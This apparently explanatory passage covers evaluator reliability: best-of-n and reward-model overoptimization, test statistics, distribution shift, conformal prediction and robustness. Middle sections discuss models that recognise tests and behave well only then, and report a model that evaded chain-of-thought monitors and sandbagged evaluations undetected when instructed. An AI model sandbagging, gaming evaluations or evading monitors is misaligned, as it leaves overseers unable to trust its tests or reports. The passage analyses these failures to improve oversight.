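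A simple bound covers every evaluator and every range of cases, which we can call A. The winner can come from A only if at least one of the n candidates does, and the chance of that is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(winner in A) ≤ P(at least one of n in A) ≤ n × P(A)

Picking the best of n can therefore multiply the probability of any range by at most n. For 100 applicants, this bounds the chance of picking a cheat at 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%. An evaluator that is reliable only in typical conditions is good enough for the employer while n is far below 1/ε, which is 1,000 here. With 1,000 applicants, the chance of picking a cheat is about 63%. If cheats were a thousand times rarer, she could compare a thousand times as many people at about the same risk.

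Undeserved low marks have the opposite effect. An applicant whose test crashed halfway through will hardly ever win, so a larger pool makes such errors rarer among the winners, though some good applicants lose out. Two tests with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in how often they are wrong about the winners, depending on whether their errors raise or lower scores.

### Picking the best-scored answer

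AI developers routinely select answers this way. They train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, using people's choices between pairs of answers. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as n grows. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then selected answers by the proxies' scores. As selection became stronger, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

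They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much likelier the selected answers have become. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 at n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α describes the early gain and β the later loss, so that the score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the loss.

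This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper uses a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant to separate several causes. In regressional Goodhart, the score is quality plus independent noise, and the winner is partly just lucky. If quality and noise follow bell curves, the expected gain in quality for each extra point of score is

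Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, an extra point of score brings only half a point of quality. But more selection never makes the winner worse, so noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score fell.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection picks answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In causal Goodhart, a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, whoever produces the candidates deliberately manipulates the evaluator. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable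 ones.

A later paper, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), explains the rise and fall mathematically. It starts from the reward model's average squared error, s², on the answers a language model ordinarily gives. The winner is one of n candidates, so its squared error is at most the sum of all their squared errors, which averages ns². Its average error is therefore at most s√n. If s is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.1 for 100 candidates and 1, the whole scale, for 10,000. The paper proves that in some cases the loss grows at about this rate, because the reward model overrates some rare answers. In its experiments with school mathematics problems, accuracy also rose and then fell as n increased.

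### Two similar reward models

Best-of-n can fail even without a separate group of answers that always get top marks. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat it as a contest between the best-scored right answer and the best-scored wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with average μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers one with average μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

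n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

Suppose the averages are one point apart and σ₁ is 1. If σ₂ is 1.2, n* is about 270,000, but if σ₂ is 1.3, it is only about 260. Yet when comparing one right answer with one wrong answer, the first reward model scores the right one higher 74% of the time and the second 73%. That percentage is the AUROC, so a developer who compared the models by AUROC would see hardly any difference. AUROC determines whether choosing the higher-scoring of two answers beats taking one at random, but accuracy at large n depends on the highest scores in each group.

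Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which leads to a rise and then a fall. This is one of four possible patterns, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same four: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline.

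More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each proxy could achieve at any n. The gain grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If that trend continued, matching the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would take a total of about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxies, growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost equally well and would mean fewer comparisons were needed, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

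Under their theory, the KL divergence should also be allowed to grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Best-of-n has a divergence close to ln n, so n should grow at most in proportion to that number.

A developer can also stop sampling early. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores as answers arrive, and stop once they reach the estimated n*. This improved accuracy on problems where further sampling did harm. But the method assumes that the group of answers with the higher average score contains the right ones, and nobody can check this while the system is running.

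Huang and colleagues instead limit how much selection can raise the probability of any one answer. Their method accepts answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be accepted, and the limit does not depend on how many answers the language model writes. If the limit is a factor of 50, a range of answers with an initial probability of 0.1% can reach at most about 5%, even after a million samples. The same limit applies to excellent answers, so the user loses some of the benefit of a very large search.

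### Training and published tests

Training on a reward model's scores can favor high-scoring answers much more strongly than picking the best of n samples. In reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, then samples from the adjusted model and repeats. The changes compound, so an answer that started with a one-in-a-billion probability could become the usual one. Best-of-n would need around a billion samples to have a good chance of finding it.

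Gao and colleagues also found that the gold score rises and then falls with reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern when developers train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It judged the answers by how often GPT-4 preferred them to existing ones. Aouad and colleagues tested an idealised form of reinforcement learning and found the same slow growth with data as for best-of-n. But they only reweighted answers the original model had already written, so their result doesn't cover answers that only repeated training would produce.

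The KL divergence also puts some limit on training. To move every answer into a range that had probability ε before training, training must produce a divergence of at least ln(1/ε), which is 6.9 when ε is one in a thousand and 20.7 when it is one in a billion. A developer who keeps the divergence well below ln(1/ε) can be sure that most answers stay outside the range. But she needs to know ε, and Gao and colleagues caution that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially.

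People who learn how an evaluator works may change what they submit to it. Grote and colleagues discuss this as performativity, where using a model changes the data it receives. In the hiring example, the test answers might spread until 30% of applicants have seen them. The employer would then have a 51% chance of hiring a cheat even if she chose between only two people. Keeping n small protects her from the risk of searching through many applicants, but not from a change in who applies.

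Developers can select for passing a test without meaning to. If they use the same test cases to choose a model and to estimate its accuracy, which Grote and colleagues call double dipping, the estimate will usually be too high. Suppose a developer tries 100 classifiers on the same 100 cases, and each classifier is guessing between two equally common answers. Their scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best will typically score about 62%. On a fresh set of cases, that classifier would score about 50%, as long as the developer doesn't use those cases to choose again.

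### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The evaluator can then judge every test case correctly, and its results can still misrepresent how the model behaves in use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 90% of tests and never mistakes a real task for one. It will then misbehave in 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of tests, a tenth of the rate in use. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 0.1% more precisely but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 1%. The tests don't sample the conditions of use, because nearly all of them contain something that gives them away and that real tasks lack.

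Selecting cases that pass the evaluator raises the share that it wrongly passes. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model: 100 always behave well, 10 behave well only in tests, and 890 misbehave everywhere. If the tests catch all 890, then 110 versions pass, and the share that behave well only in tests rises from 1% to about 9%. This can happen without any version planning it, because the developer keeps whatever passes.

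Models may also become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes evaded monitoring when testers instructed it to, and it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors detecting it.

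OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitors, which is different from a model choosing to do so. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in unrelated text, and in its other evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Tasks from a company's own work probably resemble real use better than invented scenarios. But the number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of its misbehaviour the evaluator catches. If two models each misbehaved 100 times and the evaluator caught 80 cases from one and 40 from the other, the second would seem twice as well behaved. The flag count alone can't rule out such a difference in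 detection, though Astra also does better in OpenAI's other evaluations.

### Keeping adversaries out

Vandenburgh's view that controlling access can replace robustness is convincing for a hospital's X-ray model when only radiographers can submit images and they have no reason to alter them. Controlling access may also spare the hospital the extra false alarms that can come with catching more attacks, as they did with Google DeepMind's moving-average probe.

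But best-of-n sampling can select bad answers even when nobody is attacking. The developer runs the search, so locking outsiders out doesn't prevent this. If there are 1,000 candidates and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling in the range where the evaluator fails, the winner is more likely than not to come from that range. Vandenburgh counts an error as close if it is probable enough given the verdict, so by his standard the top score is then unsafe. The example doesn't refute his standard, but applying it requires developers to consider their own search as well as hostile users.

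Restricting access works better against this kind of selection if the developer restricts her own use of the scores. She can keep one evaluator out of training and selection and use it only for a final check. The cases it fails on then stay about as rare as they were before selection, unless the evaluator she used for selection fails on the same ones. For example, the employer could interview the winner of her test, and a cheat would probably do badly unless the interview questions had leaked too. But if she keeps rejecting winners and interviewing new ones until somebody passes, she is also selecting for success in interviews.

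Access controls are weakest when the adversary might be the AI model being monitored. A monitor has to read what the model writes or computes, so a developer can't keep the model from influencing the monitor's input. OpenAI tightened the isolation of Astra and similar models inside the company, which can limit the harm a model does when a monitor misses something. Isolation can replace some robustness, but it doesn't make the absence of an alert better evidence that the model is behaving well. To get better evidence, a developer needs either a monitor that works when a model tries to evade it or good reason to believe the model won't try. Tests can't provide that reason if the model recognises them as tests.

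## What can be established about conditions that were never tested

A test shows directly only how an evaluator did on the cases in the test. To conclude anything about other cases, a developer needs an assumption that connects them with the ones she tried. The usual assumption is that the new cases come at random from the same source. She sets aside part of her labelled data as a held-out test set and never uses it to build the evaluator or to choose between versions. Grote and colleagues explain that the success rate on this set is then an unbiased estimate of the accuracy on further cases from that source. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the estimate will be badly off. For n independent cases,

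P(estimate is off by t or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With 4,600 cases, the chance of being off by two percentage points or more is at most about 5%.

This guarantee applies to the procedure before the developer draws her sample, so she may still draw an unrepresentative one and have no way to tell. She can also use the test set only once, because the same cases would not be an independent test of a revised evaluator. Grote and colleagues question whether large language models can be tested on unseen data at all, since they train on so much of the internet.

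### How many cases a condition needs

Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has lost none of 60 patients can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below about 5%.

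To show that an evaluator's error rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 cases without a mistake, or about 475 if the evaluator makes one mistake. The number of cases needed grows quickly when she wants the same assurance for many conditions.

| Conditions to certify at 1% | Cases, with 95% confidence in each condition | Cases, with 95% confidence in all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 300 |
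| Twenty | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Every combination of ten two-valued factors (1,024) | 307,200 | about 1 million |

The numbers in the last column are higher because each test has its own 5% chance of passing a bad condition. If the error rate were 1% in all twenty conditions, on average one would pass by luck.

These figures are for relevant cases only. To certify a monitor's miss rate, a developer needs 300 harmful requests in each condition. If one request in a thousand is harmful, she has to read about 300,000 requests per condition to find them. She could write the harmful requests herself, but they would represent what she thinks attackers do, which may differ from what they actually do.

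She could avoid testing all 1,024 combinations by assuming that each factor adds a fixed amount to the error rate. She would then need to estimate only eleven numbers: a starting rate and ten effects. But a monitor that works on long English prompts and on short Welsh ones may still fail on long Welsh ones, and testing one factor at a time would never reveal that failure.

### When only the mix changes

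If a developer has measured the error rate in every condition, she can work out the overall rate for a new mix by changing the shares in the weighted average. This is called reweighting. Applied to single cases, it gives each test case the weight

w = probability of such a case in use / probability of such a case in the test

Reweighting assumes that the error rate within each condition stays the same and that the test sampled every condition. If a condition is missing from the test, the formula divides by zero.

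Reweighting also gives poor estimates for conditions that were rare in the test. Suppose 990 of 1,000 test cases come from condition A and 10 from condition B, but the two are equally common in use. Each case from A gets a weight of about 0.5 and each case from B a weight of 50. A standard formula for the effective number of cases, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 40, so the estimate from the 1,000 labelled cases is about as precise as one from 40 cases drawn from the new mix.

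She also has to find out what the new mix is. If only the share of harmful requests has changed, which machine-learning researchers call label shift, she can estimate that share from how often the monitor raises an alarm. With hit rate h, false-alarm rate a and a share π of harmful requests, the monitor flags a share f = πh + (1 − π)a of the traffic, so

π = (f − a) / (h − a)

Suppose a monitor caught 90% of harmful requests in testing and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and it now flags 2.78% of all requests. If those rates still hold, 2% of requests are harmful, and the harmful requests that get through make up 0.2% of the total. But if attackers have found a new style that cuts the catch rate to 45.5%, the same number of alarms would mean that 4% of requests are harmful, and those that get through make up about 2.2% of the total. The monitor's operator can't tell these two cases apart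 without checking some of the unflagged requests.

A developer who can't predict the mix of groups an evaluator will meet can train it for the worst of several known groups. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all examples, while worst-group training minimises the average penalty in whichever group currently has the highest average. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the groups' error rates, so it can't exceed the worst group's error rate for any mix of those groups.

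Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried worst-group training on tasks that included pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water and land. The four combinations of bird and background are the groups, and waterbirds on land are rare. Worst-group training alone did little for large networks, which can fit every training example and so have almost no training error left to reduce in any group. When the researchers also kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across their tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

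The upper limit applies only to mixes of the listed groups. A bird in a snowy field belongs to none of the four groups. Waterbirds on land may also include a subgroup, such as ducks at night, that the network nearly always gets wrong.

### A bound for a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what we can infer about a domain where we have no labelled cases at all. Their answer applies to an evaluator chosen from some family of rules, such as all linear probes on one layer of a model:

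error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + D + λ

The developer can estimate the error in the old domain with a held-out test. D measures how much the two domains differ. Two rules in the family may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and D is the largest such difference for any pair. λ is the lowest total error, over both domains, that any single rule in the family can achieve.

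To prove the bound, let h be the evaluator and h* the rule with the lowest total error across the old and new domains. In the new domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most D more often than in the old domain, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The error of h in the new domain is therefore at most its error in the old domain, plus the error of h* in each domain, plus D.

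Jayabahu's secret-bit game shows how large D can be. One linear probe followed the truth with both allies and rivals, so λ was close to zero. The probe trained only on allies agreed with the first on allies but reversed nearly all of its rankings on rivals, so D was close to 1. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 100% on rivals, which is roughly what happened. D doesn't depend on the right answers, so a developer can look for two rules that agree on her old data but disagree on unlabelled examples from the new domain. If she finds them, she can't tell from the old data which one to trust.

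λ is harder to estimate because it depends on the right answers in the new domain. Suppose garden equipment makes up 10% of purchases both before and during a pandemic, and that all of these purchases are fraudulent before it and honest during it. If a rule sees only what the customer bought, it will be wrong about this 10% in one period or the other, so λ is at least 10%. D can be zero, because the purchases themselves look the same in both periods. No amount of unlabelled data would reveal the change.

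The bound is often too loose to be useful for a large neural network. The family contains so many rules that some pair will probably agree on the old data and disagree on the new, which puts D near 1. An evaluator can still do well in a new domain, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

### Guaranteed sets of answers

Conformal prediction can guarantee how often any model's output includes the right answer, by letting the model return a set of possible answers. The developer takes, say, 99 labelled cases that the model did not train on, scores how badly the model's output fits the right answer in each, and finds the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than that. If the new case comes from the same source, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so the set contains the right answer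 90% of the time. When a monitor returns both "harmful" and "harmless", its user needs to check the case some other way.

This guarantee is also an average. If 95% of cases fall in condition A and 5% in condition B, the set could contain the right answer 93% of the time in A and only 33% of the time in B, and the overall figure would still be 90%. We would prefer 90% for every kind of input, but Gibbs, Cherian and Candès note in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2025) that earlier work proved no method can promise this for all distributions from a finite sample and still give useful sets.

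Their method offers a guarantee in between: the developer lists the groups or shifts she cares about, and the chosen rate holds for all of them at once, even when the groups overlap. If the mix has changed in a known way, she can instead weight the 99 scores by the w defined above, as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Both methods require her to name the change in advance or measure it.

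Any change that alters the scores also ends the guarantee. A conformal cut-off does not adjust on its own, so a developer should recalculate it after each update to the underlying model.

### Declining to judge unfamiliar cases

If an evaluator could recognise every case unlike those in its tests and decline to judge it, nobody would need to know how it does on such cases. A developer can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but there is a limit to how well any detector can work. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs and Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. For every detector,

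share of familiar inputs rejected + share of unfamiliar inputs accepted ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

If the total variation distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is 0.3 and a detector rejects 5% of familiar inputs, it accepts at least 65% of unfamiliar ones. For photographs of Henry's barns and façades taken from the road, the distance could be zero, and a detector could then do no better than chance at telling them apart.

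A developer who builds a detector for unfamiliar inputs usually doesn't know which ones it will meet. Whatever set of inputs the detector accepts, the unfamiliar ones might all fall within it. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) shows that no detector can be guaranteed to beat random guessing unless we assume something about which unfamiliar inputs will turn up.

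Familiar inputs can also be dangerous. Suppose an evaluator is wrong about 1% of the inputs in its test set. If someone sends only inputs of that kind, the evaluator is wrong every time, even though its test set included such inputs.

Better guarantees are possible if the developer can collect unlabelled inputs from actual use. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a classifier that may abstain can have a low error rate on the inputs it judges, even if an adversary chose them, while abstaining on few familiar ones. One method looks for two rules that fit the training labels but disagree on many of the new inputs, and abstains where they disagree. The proof assumes that some rule from a limited family gives the right answer in both training and use, so it does not cover the garden equipment.

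*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises methods that use a classifier's own uncertainty or internal features to detect unfamiliar inputs. These methods measure how uncertain the classifier is between the classes it knows, and that uncertainty can be low even when the input belongs to none of them. For example, a network trained to separate cats from dogs may be confident about a picture of an aeroplane if the picture has some feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

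Language models have a similar problem with questions that have no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and extra training in reasoning made models worse at it by 24% on average. Newer models may do better, but the finding is a reason not to assume that an evaluator learns its own limits as it becomes more capable.

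### Indicators of reliability

All these methods start from a sample of cases. Philosophers of computing have proposed other grounds for trusting an algorithm, which might apply where no sample exists. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) sets out one such proposal, computational reliabilism, for machine learning. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. Reliability here means a tendency to give true outputs, so a good record is only part of the evidence for it. The rest comes from "reliability indicators", which Durán divides into three types.

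Technical indicators include validation against real data, tests on unusual inputs and a history of successful use. Scientific indicators concern whether the algorithm uses sound concepts and theories from its field, and whether people with the right expertise built it. Social indicators cover debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities. No single indicator is decisive, and their weight depends on the algorithm and its use. None requires anyone to follow the algorithm's internal calculations.

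Durán uses a neural network to show why accuracy isn't enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals, and it had an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than guessing, which they took as evidence that it hadn't merely memorised noise. Durán still denies that anyone was justified in believing its verdicts, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances and the network used no theory of either. A network could also score well on the test and fail on everyone else if the photographs of convicted people differed from the others in some incidental way, as the Covid X-rays did.

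Indicators can also be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was reportedly successful in the United States, though Durán says many of the claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched the local doctors' judgement. The doctors may not always have been right, but a hospital in Seoul could not simply rely on the indicators used in New York.

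Grote and colleagues object that computational reliabilism "presupposes what it means to provide". Some of these indicators, such as a history of successful use and the approval of experts, are good evidence only in a field that already has sound standards for using such algorithms. Machine learning is unsettling those standards in criminal justice and medicine, and people disagree about how much weight a judge should give to a computer's estimate of risk. The objection is strongest for new kinds of evaluator, such as deception probes, because nobody has decades of experience with them, whereas doctors have long agreed on how to judge a blood test.

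Paul Humphreys raised a different objection, that one terrible error can be reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* by separating random errors from systematic ones. We may treat an error as bad luck if a second run under similar conditions doesn't repeat it. If it recurs, it is probably systematic, and we should look for an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, the indicators for a face-recognition program that worked on uncovered faces became inadequate when people began wearing surgical masks. Durán recommends suspending trust in the program until the masks come off or someone adapts it.

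That is good advice for a border guard, who can see the masks, but it helps less when people can't recognise the conditions in which a system fails. Durán's example of a missing indicator is NarxCare, a program that scores patients for the risk of drug misuse. It wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had thought of pets, so nobody knew when to suspend trust. Durán proposes giving more weight to debate and cross-checking in such cases, though he admits that missing indicators are hard to deal with because they involve ignorance. Running the program again would have produced the same wrong flag, and that repetition would reveal a systematic error only to someone who already knew the flag was wrong.

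### Who is relying on it, and for what

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) think that computational reliabilism leaves out the user. An algorithm's output becomes a belief only when someone interprets it, so the process whose reliability matters includes that person. They discuss KIARA, a project developing rescue robots that can explore dangerous buildings. Suppose the robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for the developer and an unreliable one for the novice.

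They also argue that the required share of true beliefs rises with the stakes. They use a familiar philosophical example in which someone remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays and puts off depositing a cheque. If a delay would cost her a small fine, we may say she knows the bank will be open, but if it would be disastrous, we may deny this until she has checked the hours.

Many philosophers would say instead that she knows just as much in both cases but needs better evidence before acting when more is at stake. The practical result is much the same for someone testing an evaluator. If higher stakes lower the acceptable error rate from 1% to 0.1%, then by the rule of three the tester needs 3,000 error-free cases for each condition instead of 300.

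Few users can run such tests or judge the experts who do, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to assess the algorithm and its users together. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" that lists the main parts, the design choices, the problems they foresee and what they have done about them. The robot's radiation map, for example, is designed for solid sources, so it may mislead a police officer in a laboratory contaminated by gas or liquid. A certifier who knows this can require the officer's training to cover it. Certification thus helps users recognise conditions in which the developers know the algorithm can fail, but it can't do this for conditions that nobody has thought of.

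### Robust to which changes

A claim that an evaluator is robust is incomplete until we add what it is robust to. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness with four parts. The target is whatever should stay stable, such as a monitor's hit rate. The modifier is what may change, such as the length of the prompts. The domain D is the set of changes that count, and the tolerance α is the largest acceptable change in the target. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

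for every m in D, distance(T, T when we set M to m) ≤ α

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of short attacks, the domain is every length up to 100,000 tokens, and the tolerance is five percentage points. The monitor is robust if it catches between 90% and 100% of attacks at every length. If the rate falls to 60% at 80,000 tokens, the monitor is not robust, even if people rarely send prompts that long. If the developer claims robustness only up to 50,000 tokens, the same monitor may qualify, just as an instrument maker can specify a narrower operating range.

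The definition requires stability throughout the domain, but a developer can test only some of it. To draw conclusions about the prompt lengths between those she tests, she has to assume something more, for example that the hit rate never rises as prompts get longer. Testing the longest prompts would then be enough to rule out a large fall. Freiesleben and Grote think the domain should contain the changes we can reasonably expect. They also think the tolerance should depend on the use, so a medical system should be allowed to lose less accuracy than a filter for emails from fraudulent publishers.

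A developer's expectations about the conditions a model will meet can be too narrow. One model graded eye photographs for diabetic damage as well as certified specialists did during development. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. A developer who had not thought of lighting would have left it out of the conditions her claim of robustness covered, and the claim could have been true but of little use to those clinics.

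Under one natural definition of robustness, requiring it everywhere rules out every useful classifier, as Hornischer (2025) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*. Suppose a program classifies pictures of handwritten digits, and we require that whenever it calls a picture a 2, it also calls every realistic picture within some fixed distance of it a 2. Suppose also that we can turn any realistic picture into any other through a series of realistic pictures, each within that distance of the last. If the program calls the first picture in a series a 2, it must call the next one a 2, and so on to the end, even if the last picture is of a 3. The only programs that meet the requirement therefore call every realistic picture a 2 or none of them.

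Hornischer's main theorem derives a similar conclusion from four general principles about robust and trustworthy behaviour, without assuming that such a series exists. We could let the required distance vary from picture to picture, but he considers this too weak, since the distance could be tiny exactly where we need robustness. He finds a probabilistic version more promising. Somewhere between a 2 and a 3 the right answer also changes, or stops being clear, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. But it does mean that a useful evaluator must have borderline cases, in which a small change alters its verdict, and that a sensible demand for robustness has to allow for them.

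### Understanding why an evaluator works

We sometimes trust a device in untested conditions because we understand how it works. Such understanding can also show where a device will fail. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software that had worked properly in Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into its flight in 1996, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. As Durán recounts, the software had tried to store a number representing horizontal velocity in a format with 16 binary digits, and the number was too large. The largest number that format can hold is 32,767. Ariane 4's successful flights could not have revealed the problem if they never reached that value, but an engineer could have predicted the failure without a launch by comparing the limit with Ariane 5's planned flight path.

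Understanding how an evaluator works can also justify trusting it in untested conditions. Extra tokens can't lower a MultiMax probe's score unless they change the activations of the tokens already there. In most language models, a token's activations don't depend on the text after it. So if the probe flags an attack by itself, it will also flag the attack followed by any amount of other text. This can be proved without testing any long prompts. But the proof doesn't cover text placed before the attack, because that text can change the attack's activations. It also doesn't limit false alarms, which became more common in long prompts.

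In both examples, we know which step of the calculation matters in the new condition and can check that step. This is much harder for the parts of a network that training has shaped. Grote and colleagues describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Someone who discovers this can predict that it will fail on a husky in the snow. Finding that a classifier uses the shape of the animal's muzzle removes one reason for doubt, but it gives weaker grounds for predicting success, because the classifier may also use other features and may detect the muzzle's shape poorly in the dark. Vandenburgh requires a model to register the right features, but such a model can still go wrong when something interferes with those features.

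Understanding how an evaluator works can justify trusting it in an untested condition, but only if the explanation covers everything that could change its verdict there. Partial explanations are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. Explanations may be unnecessary in familiar conditions, as some philosophers think, if the test data represent those conditions and there are good safeguards around the evaluator. That reasoning doesn't extend to conditions that the test data don't represent.

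The tools that explain neural networks can also be unreliable. Grote and colleagues cite studies in which leading tools gave wrong explanations, disagreed with one another or could be deliberately fooled. An explanation tool is an evaluator too, since people use its output as evidence about a model. A developer who uses one to justify trusting a probe in an untested condition needs some reason to think the tool works in that condition.
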